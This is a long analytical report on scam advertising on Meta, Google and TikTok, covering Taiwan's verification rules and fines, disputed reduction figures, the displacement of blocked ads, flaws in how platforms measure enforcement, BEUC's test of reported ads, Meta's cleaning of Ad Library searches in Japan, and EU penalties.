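The fines so far have been much smaller than Meta feared. In May 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two ads that didn't disclose who was behind them (Taipei Times, 2025). The Taiwanese law firm Winkler Partners concluded from this that the ministry would fine platforms for each offending ad, which could become expensive for a company with many of them (*Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*).

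The next fine, in June, was NT$15 million for 23 cases. The ministry found a "major systematic oversight" in how Facebook managed its ads, Taipei Times reported. The third fine was only NT$2.5 million, although Taipei's city government had reported 1,763 ads. Meta had removed 77 of them too late, and the other 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser, according to TVBS News. The fine works out to about NT$1,400 (less than US$50) per ad. At the legal minimum of NT$200,000 each, fines for the 1,686 ads without proper disclosure would have totaled NT$337 million, so the ministry evidently punished the whole batch as one failure.

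Meta had a partial excuse for the late removals. The Ministry of Digital Affairs explains in *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* that the city had sent its notices on paper, so someone had to retype each web address and could easily confuse a 1 with an l or a 0 with an O. The ministry told Meta to handle paper notices faster and opened an electronic reporting system to local governments.

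Meta's fines for 2025 came to about $590,000, which it earns in Taiwan in less than three hours. SET News (2026) reported that in September 2026 opposition lawmakers complained that the average fine was only NT$31,000 per case and called for a clear scale of penalties. The threat of a $180,000 fine per ad was enough to make Meta start verifying advertisers, but it may be less effective at making Meta verify them carefully, now that the company knows what violations have cost in practice.

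### Did scam ads fall by 96 per cent or 29?

The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam ads by 96 per cent and impersonation ads by 94 per cent over the past year. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it.

Two other counts cover the first months of 2025. Chen Yu-ching (2025), writing for the financial news site Anue, described the financial regulator's tally of scam ads found and reported under a scheme it runs with Meta and Google. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) gives the government's Anti-fraud Command Center's count of fraud cases, regardless of how the scammer reached the victim.

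| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital Affairs, quoted by Reuters | Investment scam ads | About a year, to late 2025 | −96% |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs, quoted by Reuters | Ads impersonating someone | About a year, to late 2025 | −94% |
| Meta, quoted by Reuters | Scam ads where verification was compulsory | Immediately after it began | Up to −29% |
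| Financial regulator, quoted by Chen Yu-ching | Scam ads reported on Meta and Google | January–May 2025, against a year earlier | +7% |
| Anti-fraud Command Center, quoted by TVBS News | Investment fraud cases per day | December 2024 to March 2025 | −52% (from 186 to 90) |

The ministry's figures cover two kinds of ad that police and regulators were already targeting. Meta's tests seem to have covered scam ads in general, presumably including fake shops and other kinds that officials had focused on less.

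Meta was also trying to measure the effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures include the effect of everything that happened during the year. Meta was acting against scams worldwide during that time. Taiwan was using its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, and it gave platforms 24 hours to remove any ad the authorities reported. Its public reporting site has received more than a million reports and led to the removal of over 500,000 scam ads and messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*.

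If both figures were right and applied to the same ads, verification would have reduced every 100 scam ads to 71, and the other measures would have had to reduce those 71 to 4, a cut of 94 per cent. Most of the fall would therefore have come from something other than verification, unless the checks became much more effective after the first few months.

The ministry's figures may also be too high. Reuters doesn't report how the ministry calculated them. To find scam ads, the Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned techniques that include picking out keywords typical of fraud. If it used the same techniques to count the ads, scammers who changed their wording could have disappeared from the count while still advertising.

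The financial regulator's tally is hard to reconcile with a 96 per cent fall. The tally depends on how hard people look, so it could rise slightly even as the number of ads fell. But if ads had already fallen by 96 per cent by early 2025, the regulator must have been finding each one about 27 times as often as before. More likely, much of the fall came after May, or the two agencies were counting different ads.

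The number of victims is a better measure of harm, and investment fraud fell by more than half, from 186 cases a day to 90. But other kinds of fraud fell by 20 per cent over the same months, so something besides the new ad rules may have been reducing fraud generally. If investment fraud had also fallen by 20 per cent, there would have been about 149 cases a day, and the actual number was about 40 per cent lower. That difference is only a rough estimate of the rules' effect, because the rules also cover ads for other scams, and police and banks were making special efforts against investment fraud.

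Meta's figure of 29 per cent is probably the best estimate of how much identity checks alone reduce scam ads at first. The reduction is worthwhile, but it is the largest Meta found, so at least 71 per cent of scam ads keep running.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets advertisers choose several countries for the same ad, and its software divides the budget among them. Suppose a scammer pays $1,000 a day to advertise in Taiwan, Australia, Italy and Canada, and the software spends $400 of it in Taiwan. If Meta blocks the ad in Taiwan because the scammer hasn't passed the identity check, the software can spend the whole $1,000 in the other three countries. The ad then appears about two thirds more often there, and Meta earns the same amount.

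Meta found this kind of displacement in its experiments. Scam ads decreased in Taiwan, but the system showed the blocked ads more often in other markets, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. "This would go for harm as well," according to a March 2025 document. Staff concluded that Meta would mostly move scams elsewhere unless it enforced verification worldwide.

Some scams are harder to move to other countries. An ad in which a Taiwanese television host recommends Taiwanese shares is of little use in Italy. The scammers must get past the check, find another way to reach people in Taiwan, or write a new ad for somewhere else. This may be another reason investment and impersonation ads fell more than scam ads in general.

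A government that requires verification can therefore protect its own public while making things slightly worse for people in other countries. Taiwan has only 23 million people, so the ads it turns away may be hardly noticeable once spread across the rest of the world. If the EU did the same, the remaining countries would get far more of these ads and have a stronger reason to pass their own laws. Staff warned of this in briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, though Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw them.

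Displacement also makes national laws look more effective than they are. A researcher who compared Taiwan with countries that had no checks would count both Taiwan's improvement and the other countries' deterioration as benefits of the law.

A worldwide rule would prevent scammers from using software to avoid identity checks by switching countries, although they could still move to another platform or to unpaid posts. Meta could get part of the same benefit without a new law. When an advertiser ignores a request for identification in Taiwan, Meta could hold that advertiser's ads everywhere until it has checked them. Some honest firms would stop advertising in Taiwan to avoid the paperwork, so ignoring a request should lead to a review rather than a ban.

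### Ways past the check

According to one of Meta's analyses, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this refers to the total amount, a third of the problematic ads came from advertisers who had submitted their details, and blocking every unverified advertiser would have removed at most two thirds of those ads.

Scammers can submit forged documents, and some in China were already making them with AI. To guard against forgery, Taiwan requires advertisers who apply online to send an identity document and pass at least one further check from a list published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. One option is a live video in which the applicant holds up the document and may have to answer random questions, with safeguards against masks, recordings and simulated faces. Another is a match with a bank account. But the list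 also includes one-time passwords, which may prove only that the applicant controls a phone number. Winkler Partners explain that platforms choose the method according to the advertiser's risk, so a scammer who seems low-risk may get an easy check.

Even the video check establishes only that the applicant is a real person with a real document, not whether someone is paying that person to apply. A company can verify itself with its registration certificate, and a shell company may have a genuine one. A February 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times warned that scammers could keep advertising through shell companies overseas.

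Scammers can also use an account that someone else has verified, by renting it from an agency or stealing it. Taiwan's rules partly address the use of agencies by requiring an agent to show its own identification and the client's written authorisation, which should let the platform identify the client. But an initial check can't stop someone from stealing the account later, as happened with American political ads.

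Scammers were still getting onto platforms after 20 months of compulsory verification. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs said they frequently changed accounts and impersonated other people to avoid detection. It asked platforms to improve their blacklists and identify related accounts so that banned advertisers couldn't return. TikTok reported that over two quarters it had removed 45,063 scam ads in response to official reports and acted against 784 advertisers. That is about 57 ads per advertiser, so keeping out a few hundred advertisers could greatly reduce the number of scam ads.

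### Does Google have fewer scams?

Google had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers worldwide by 2025, and its rules in Taiwan went further. According to Liu Wen-yu (2024), from 2022 it accepted financial ads there only from firms that local regulators had authorised, and in 2023 it began limiting how widely some advertisers could show their ads, partly to stop scammers from advertising heavily through new accounts. The licence requirement is harder to get around than an identity check, because a scammer with a genuine passport still can't advertise investments without a regulator's authorisation.

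Official counts in Taiwan do show fewer scams on Google. It accounted for 3 per cent of the investment scam ads that police reported to the two companies in the second quarter of 2024, and about 14 per cent of the financial regulator's tally from April 2023 to May 2025.

Verification may be one reason for the difference, but Meta's ads are also easier to investigate. Anyone can search the Ad Library for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit", which is harder in Google's equivalent. People also see different kinds of ads when they search than when they scroll through Facebook. A better test would compare scam ads on Google before and after it verified the advertisers, but Google doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. In 2025 it suspended more than 24.9 million accounts worldwide, so many rule-breakers were still trying to use its services.

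### Why Meta resisted

Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. Meta might also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. That is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta attributed to its higher-risk scam ads, so staff must have expected to lose some other advertisers as well.

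A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Meta found this too expensive, according to one document, but its spokesman said it had turned the company down because the process took too long. Managers also worried that if everyone had to pass an identity check, fewer businesses might pay for "Verified for Business", a subscription costing up to $349.99 a month that includes a check and a badge.

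Displacement helps explain why Meta gave in to Taiwan but resisted a general rule. When one small market requires verification, Meta can earn much of the lost revenue back elsewhere, but it can't do that if every market requires it. A mid-2024 strategy document described compulsory worldwide verification as a "black swan", an unlikely event with disastrous consequences.

Meta adopted what its staff called a "reactive only" approach, verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Its internal playbook described how staff could delay such laws. About a year before an expected law, they should offer the regulator a voluntary scheme and ask for time to see whether it worked. After six months, Meta should make verification compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still insisted on checking everyone, staff should seek an extension. Yet Meta's documents indicate that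 it could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks.

In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators write a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that the city had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The Hong Kong regulators involved said they had no power to impose verification, and Google said it had joined independently. Meta also removed scam ads in Japan that officials were likely to find in the Ad Library, and Japan decided not to make verification mandatory.

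Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools that had more effect. Meta's tests support him on this point, since most scam ads survived the checks. But they don't justify the delays, given that Meta staff wrote in November 2024 that such checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

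### The rules in late 2026

Singapore will soon provide another test of identity checks. Reuters counted it among the few places that already required verification, but officials said at the end of 2025 that they would broaden the rules. By 31 January 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers' identities using government-issued records and block financial ads from unlicensed firms, or face fines of up to S$1 million (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*).

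The new code's results may be hard to interpret because fraud in Singapore was already falling. Chee's *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by more than 27 per cent in 2025, before the code. Leong Zhen Yang, a lawyer interviewed for the article, wants platforms to repeat the checks, since a firm can lose its licence or change owners after passing. He also expects scammers to turn to ordinary posts, livestreams and private messages, which the rules for paid ads don't cover. For now they still buy ads. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026) counts at least 246 reports from victims since July, with losses of at least S$1.4 million.

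Taiwan amended its fraud law in January 2026, but the articles listed by the Presidential Office (2026) don't include those on advertising platforms.

Meta aims to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers, up from 55 per cent in 2024. If it succeeds, unverified scammers blocked in one country will have fewer other places to advertise. But the effect depends heavily on what Meta accepts as verification. In November 2024, when staff were considering a voluntary commitment of this kind, they listed as one advantage that Meta could "set our own definitions".

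## How success is counted: 900 reported ads in Europe and the ad searches in Japan

Taiwan's government and Meta disagreed about the effect of the same law partly because they counted different things. Platforms mostly count removals when they describe their own work. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads of all kinds that year, over 99 per cent of them before anyone saw them, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*.

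These figures may well be accurate, but they leave out the scam ads that the companies never caught.

### Removals can rise while users see more scams

Google linked 602 million of the ads it stopped in 2025 to scams, 45 per cent more than the 415 million scam ads it had removed the year before, according to Platformer. Google may have become better at catching scam ads, or scammers may have submitted more of them. Platformer compared the 415 million with Meta's 134 million to suggest that Meta does worse than its peers, but a company may also remove more scam ads because it receives more.

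Suppose that on a hypothetical platform, each scam ad that escapes removal gets 10,000 views. For simplicity, this example leaves out any views that the other ads get before the platform removes them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads submitted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Scam ads removed | 800 | 2,500 |
| Share of removals made before any user report | 90% | 95% |
| Scam ads missed | 200 | 500 |
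| Views of the missed ads | 2 million | 5 million |

In the second year, the platform removes three times as many scam ads, catches a slightly larger share of all scam ads, and acts on more of them before anyone complains. It could truthfully report all of this as progress, even though its users see two and a half times as many scams. AI makes this outcome more likely because it lets scammers produce extra versions of an ad at almost no cost.

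The percentages are easy to misread too. In one place, Google's report describes the 99 per cent as a share of the ads it blocked or removed. In another, it says Google blocked over 99 per cent of "policy-violating ads" before they ran, and Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* uses almost the same words. Google can't count ads it never finds, so the figure doesn't show that Google misses fewer than one bad ad in a hundred, as the second wording might suggest. A platform that found only 100 of 10,000 scam ads, 99 of them before they ran, could also report 99 per cent.

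Meta's 92 per cent is weaker still, because it counts ads removed before anyone reported them, even if people had already seen them. An ad could reach a million people and still count if none of them reported it. Users had to report the other 8 per cent, nearly 13 million ads, before Meta removed them.

Meta itself argued against judging enforcement this way in 2021, after press reports based on leaked documents had questioned its record on hate speech. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), Meta's vice-president for integrity, wrote that "focusing just on content removals is the wrong way" to look at the problem, and that the share of removals made before a user report "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta preferred to be judged on prevalence, which for hate speech was 0.05 per cent of views.

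To measure prevalence, the company samples what people see and has reviewers label what shouldn't be there. Facebook (2019) compares this to testing air for pollution. An ad that the company never finds, or finds and wrongly leaves up, increases prevalence but not the number of removals.

Meta still publishes prevalence for other problems. In its March 2026 report, it put violent and graphic content at 0.15 to 0.16 per cent of views on Facebook. For scam ads, it gave only the removal total and the 92 per cent figure, and promised more comprehensive data in future. The estimate of 15 billion scam ads a day shows that Meta's staff can measure exposure. Dividing that estimate by the total number of ads shown in a day, which Meta must know, would give the prevalence.

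### Fewer reports

Meta's other evidence of progress is the 58 per cent fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gives a fall of more than 50 per cent over 15 months, which fits the same trend. Meta doesn't say how many reports there were at the start or the end.

A fall this large is some evidence that people saw fewer scams. But most people who see a scam don't report it, so a small change in how willing they are to report can change the number of reports a lot. In 2023, users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters' messages. In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that there were 22 billion unpaid scam attempts of all kinds a day, including messages, fake profiles and classified ads, according to the Reuters articles that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. If both figures held at the same time, there was very roughly one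 valid report for every 1.5 million attempts.

Some people may also have given up, since Meta had mishandled 96 per cent of those valid reports. To improve, its safety staff set a goal of dismissing no more than 75 per cent. Erin West, a former Californian prosecutor who runs an anti-scam charity, told Reuters she didn't know if she had ever seen a user report get something taken down.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission legally bound Meta to its promise of a reporting tool reachable within two clicks, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). If the tool works, Europeans may well report more scam ads next year even if they see fewer.

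### The 893 reports

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, tested how platforms handle reports from outsiders. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it and its member groups in 13 countries looked for illegal financial ads on the services of Meta, TikTok and Google. They reported 893 ads and recorded the responses, which appear in BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026).

| | Ads reported | Platform removed the ad | Platform rejected the report | Platform ignored the report | Ad gone before review |
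|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |
| All | 893 | 243 (27%) | 297 (33%) | 168 (19%) | 185 (21%) |

Overall, the platforms removed 27 per cent of the ads after a report and rejected or ignored 52 per cent of the reports. The 43 per cent often cited in accounts of the test is the share of reports that Meta rejected.

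TikTok has the lowest removal rate, mainly because so many of its reported ads were gone by the time it looked. Of the ads still there, TikTok removed 35 per cent and Meta 32 per cent. TikTok usually said that the advertiser had withdrawn the missing ads, but in at least one case the French group Que Choisir Ensemble found that the ad still seemed to be online, according to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026). Where TikTok was right, the advertiser may have finished with the ad, as happens with investment scammers who run campaigns for only a few hours.

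Google's 60 per cent is the best result, but it is based on only 30 ads. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. BEUC blames its limited resources for the small number and says it doesn't mean that Google has fewer scams. Google's ad library also allows searches only by advertiser name or website, so the groups couldn't search for phrases as they did with Meta and TikTok.

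### How the groups chose the ads

The groups found most of the ads by searching the platforms' ad libraries for words such as "investment", "cryptocurrency", "loan" and "cash". They checked each ad for signs of illegality, such as a company missing from the EU's registers of financial firms, a loan offered "without verification", or a crypto product described as safe. The groups tried to report only blatant cases, though BEUC concedes that a few were open to different legal interpretations.

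Some of the ads may have been illegal without being scams. Most examples in the annex offer fast loans or trading courses, and none is clearly a celebrity deepfake. A lender who promises "money in 2 minutes" may provide a real loan at an illegally high price, or may charge an upfront fee and vanish, which financial supervisors warn is common. The groups judged the ads by their wording and the companies' registration, and BEUC doesn't report that they applied for any of the loans.

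That uncertainty gives the platforms only a weak, partial excuse for rejecting reports, because Meta and TikTok both forbid ads for short-term payday loans. These ads were also much easier to recognise than a cloaked page or a well-made deepfake, because the suspicious promise was in the text.

The platforms didn't apply a consistent standard either. BEUC sent Meta reports on two ads that promised fast loans in identical words, and made the same legal argument in both. Meta rejected one report and responded to the other by saying it was unclear which law the ad broke. TikTok removed one of two similar ads and claimed that the evidence against the other was insufficient.

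Some of Meta's 216 rejections may have been unrelated to the ads themselves. Its form asks for a link to the ad, but BEUC found that Meta always rejected reports containing a link and responded only to those that gave the ad's identification number instead. Meta told the Slovenian consumer group that the group had sent a link to the whole Ad Library. The group wrote back to deny this, which few ordinary users would have done, and Meta took the ad down.

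BEUC also found that Meta removed almost all the ads reported by trusted flaggers, organisations with official status under EU law whose reports platforms must handle first. BEUC gives no numbers, and trusted flaggers may write better reports. But if the ads were similar, Meta could recognise them when it looked properly, and the low removal rate for everyone else came from how it handled their reports. Meta still rejected some trusted flaggers' reports, including one about an ad promising a passive income of €30,000 a month.

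### What the test can and can't contradict

Google and Meta rejected the complaints that BEUC and 29 of its members filed over these results in May 2026. A Google spokesperson repeated that it blocks over 99 per cent of violating ads before they run, and Meta repeated its figures of 159 million removals and 92 per cent, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints* (2026). TikTok said it acts against violations and that scammers constantly adapt.

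None of this answers BEUC, because nearly all the ads in its test had already got through the systems the companies were praising. Google could stop 99 per cent of bad ads and still handle reports about the rest badly. BEUC's 27 per cent covers only ads that had passed review, contained an obvious keyword and were reported by a consumer group, so it isn't the share of all scam ads that platforms remove.

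Other consumer groups have avoided the ad libraries' limits by starting from known scams. BEUC reports that the German federation vzbv checked 650 web addresses of fake shops and found that half had advertised on Google or Meta. Ads for the top five were shown at least 134 million times on Google's platforms. Evidently, a few scammers can still reach a very large audience when the blocking rate is high.

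The 27 per cent may also understate what the platforms eventually removed. For example, the groups reported four ads by a Facebook advertiser called Fast Loan. Meta removed one, the advertiser withdrew two, and Meta ignored the report about the other. When the groups looked again a few weeks later, Meta had marked three of the four as removed for breaking its rules. BEUC says more than 300 of the ads were still active on Meta, but that figure may therefore be too high, because it adds the reports Meta had rejected to those it had ignored.

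But Fast Loan's account was still open. TikTok also removed one of nine ads by Tripsoft Limited and said in its ad library that it had suspended the account, but BEUC later found the account still active. Of 20 advertisers that the groups reported to Google, three lost their accounts, and the others, including Payday Loans Ltd, kept theirs.

### When the rules leave out the scam

All the platforms' figures also depend on what they count as a scam. Of the 146 examples that Singapore's police sent Meta in autumn 2024, only about 34 broke Meta's written rules. Meta's staff said the other 112 or so "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

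The police didn't choose their examples at random, so this doesn't mean that Meta's rules miss 77 per cent of all scams. But if Meta had removed the 34 ads or posts that broke its rules and left up the other 112, it could have recorded no failures. An estimate of prevalence would also leave out scams that the rules allow if Meta's reviewers labelled the sample by those rules. Measured prevalence could also fall because Meta narrowed a rule, or rise because it improved one.

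### The searches in Japan

Officials who distrust a platform's figures can search its ad library themselves. Japanese regulators did this in 2024, when fake investments and AI-made celebrity endorsements were widespread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. According to documents Reuters described, Meta knew that the regulators were using Ad Library searches as a "simple test" of how well it handled scams.

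Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They said they aimed to manage the "prevalence perception" of scam ads and make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

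The effort worked within a few months. Staff found fewer than 100 ads in its last week and none in its last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent member of parliament for the governing party, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan didn't make verification compulsory, though Reuters doesn't show that the clean search results were the reason. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and elsewhere.

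Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. He pointed out that Meta also removes these ads from its platforms, and said fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. He is partly right. The deleted ads could no longer deceive anyone, and because staff searched for well-known names, they probably removed some of the more dangerous ones.

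But the searches could find nothing even if the total had barely fallen. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in Japan and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the searches will find nothing, but the total will have fallen by only 5 per cent. Nobody outside Meta knows what proportion of the scam ads in Japan the searches actually find. Bitdefender found investment scam campaigns aimed at Japan in early 2026, so scammers did keep advertising there.

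Before Meta knew about the test, the regulators' searches were a reasonable guide to scam ads overall, because better ad review would have reduced the ads regulators could find and the ads they couldn't by roughly the same proportion. That stopped being true once staff worked directly on the search results. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve the measure itself. This can happen without bad faith, since a manager with limited staff and a worried government would naturally have the staff start with the ads the government could see.

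Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the result "regulatory theater". Removing the ads that common searches turn up also affects everyone else who relies on the Ad Library. If Meta was doing this in Europe too, BEUC would have found fewer ads than it otherwise would. TTP's count of American benefits advertisers was less vulnerable to this, because TTP started from lists of the biggest spenders.

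Regulators could make these tests much harder to prepare for by changing the search terms each time and keeping some of them secret. If scam ads fell by 90 per cent in searches using the familiar terms but by only 10 per cent in searches using the secret ones, most of the improvement would be confined to the searches platforms expected regulators to run.

### What a sound measure needs

A random sample of the ads people see is better than any list of search terms, because nobody can know in advance which ads it will include. The sample should be drawn from views rather than ads, so that an ad with a million views is a million times as likely to be picked as an ad with one.

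The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If 1 per cent of ad showings are scams, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100, and chance will usually keep the number between 80 and 120. A fall to 50 the next year would be a real improvement. But if the prevalence is only 0.05 per cent, as Meta reported for hate speech, the same sample will contain about five scams, and a fall to three could easily be chance. A sample of a million showings would contain about 500 scams, enough to detect a change of a fifth.

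Labelling the sample is harder than drawing it. Reviewers have to see the page a victim would see, or they will count cloaked scams as honest ads. Changes in labelling can also be mistaken for changes on the platform. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025, which the company attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If a similar model screens the ads, both may miss the same scam, which would then be absent from both the removals and the estimate of missed scams.

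Meta's system shows more scam ads to people who click on them, so an average can hide how often the people most at risk see them. Meta could publish the prevalence separately by country, by age group, and for people who had recently clicked on an ad that it later removed as a scam.

Outside auditors could draw the sample themselves, or at least relabel part of it, using a definition of a scam that the platform didn't write. Meta has accepted outside scrutiny of its measurements before. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes giving an advisory group confidential details of how the company samples and labels content, and in 2021 Rosen promised an audit by the accounting firm EY. But auditors help only if their task includes scams, and the independent audit that EU law requires of Meta doesn't consider online fraud, according to BEUC.

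Researchers can also study platforms without relying on what the companies report about themselves. Ofcom's *Behavioural audit of services with advertisement functionality methodology* describes how the British communications regulator did this with research accounts on seven services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. Such accounts can show how easy it is to place or report an ad. They are less suited to measuring how common scams are, because a new account has no history of clicking on scams and may see fewer of them than a victim would.

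Platforms should also publish how long they take to remove a scam ad and, preferably, how many times it was viewed before removal. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argued that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes was far worse than a piece seen ten times in half an hour. The same is true of an ad that collects phone numbers. In BEUC's test, Google took 22 days to answer one report and then asked for the ad's web address.

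The number of banned advertisers who return would show most directly whether bans work, but no platform in these cases has published it. A platform can report a low return rate because it doesn't recognise those who return, so an auditor would have to search for them independently, using phone numbers, landing pages and payment details. Official figures have not helped so far. EU law requires platforms to suspend accounts that frequently post illegal content and to report how many they suspend, but BEUC found that Meta, TikTok and Google had all reported zero. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts worldwide in 2025, so it presumably records its suspensions under its own rules rather than under that law.

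Victims' losses are the hardest figure for a platform to lower without reducing the harm, because deleting ads from search results doesn't change what people tell their bank or the police. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90 per cent of victims of social media fraud there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States.

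Losses are a slow and imprecise measure. Victims may take months to complain, if they complain at all. The totals also include scams that began with an unpaid post or a message, and they can fall because banks have become better at stopping payments. Losses are most useful alongside the prevalence of scam ads. If prevalence halved while losses from scams that began with an ad stayed the same, the platform would probably have removed the ads that deceived the fewest people.

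## Legal attempts to make platforms bear the cost

When a scam ad works, the victim loses money and the bank sometimes has to refund it, but the platform keeps what the scammer paid for the ad. Governments and victims are trying to change that through fines, repayment laws and lawsuits.

### When a fine deters

According to Reuters articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. They concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". In another document, Meta treated fines as certain and expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which it earned from these higher-risk ads in a little over seven weeks.

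Suppose a company cares only about money. Ignoring the problem brings it a gain, G, but with probability q it will have to pay a fine, F. The fine deters the company only if

q × F > G

With a fine of $1 billion and a gain of $3.5 billion, the fine is too small even if it is certain.

Meta gains less from these ads than the revenue they bring in, because it could sell the space to someone else. In the invented auction described earlier, banning the suspect cost Meta only $2 of the $7 the suspect had been paying. At that ratio, Meta would gain about $1 billion every six months by leaving these ads up, so a $1 billion fine, even if it were certain to be imposed, would cancel out only half a year's gain. Regulators take much longer than that: the European Commission opened its current case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings more than two and a half years later. By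 then, the gain at this rate would have passed $5 billion.

Strictly, q should be the amount by which better behaviour lowers the chance of a fine, because a fine gives a company no reason to change if it expects to be fined either way.

Meta's staff calculated that rules making the company liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. In 2025, Meta gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its legal, regulatory, financial and reputational risks.

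### The Commission's findings of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission said millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and the Commission thinks Meta did both badly. The Act doesn't make a platform pay for each scam ad.

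According to the Commission, Meta didn't look closely enough at tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI-made videos in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The lack of progress over Meta's first four annual assessments could increase the fine, which depends partly on how long a violation lasted and whether it recurred. The Commission also criticises Meta's detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting ads.

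It suggests that Meta verify advertisers, train its reviewers better, exchange warnings with banks and make it easy to report ads in bulk, which would help someone who finds 59 copies of the same ad. But none of the suggestions includes a target for how many scam ads users see, so Meta could adopt them all without anyone knowing whether they had worked.

"We flat out reject this," Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote, according to Markovic. He said the findings weren't conclusive and left out work that users don't see, such as helping police disrupt the compounds where scammers operate. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission may still change its mind.

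If it doesn't, the Commission can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is roughly $12 billion on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. A fine of that size would deter a company that stood to gain $5 billion if the company thought the fine more than about 40 per cent likely. But the Commission may fine Meta far less than the maximum. It fined the online retailer Temu €200 million in a case about illegal products, according to EUbusiness' *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine* (2026).

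The table shows how long Meta would take to earn various penalties from its higher-risk scam ads, at $7 billion a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| All of Taiwan's fines on Meta for 2025 | $590,000 | 44 minutes |
| Maximum initial fine under Singapore's 2025 order | S$1 million | About an hour |
| Australia's maximum for one violation, from 2027 | A$50 million | Less than 2 days |
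| A fine the size of Temu's | €200 million | About 12 days |
| The most Meta expected to pay | $1 billion | 7 weeks |
| The EU maximum, on 2025 revenue | $12 billion | Nearly 21 months |

The comparison is unfair to smaller jurisdictions because it measures a local fine against worldwide revenue. Singapore's fine only needs to exceed what Meta earns from scam ads in Singapore.

### Europe's payment rules

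The EU is also about to make platforms repay some losses. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up will have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims. René Repasi, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, called this a win but said it would apply "in certain cases".

Those cases don't seem to include most of the investment scams described earlier. The Council of the European Union's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) links the platform's debt to two kinds of refund. A customer's bank must refund payments that the customer never approved, and payments that the customer approved because a fraudster pretended to be the bank.

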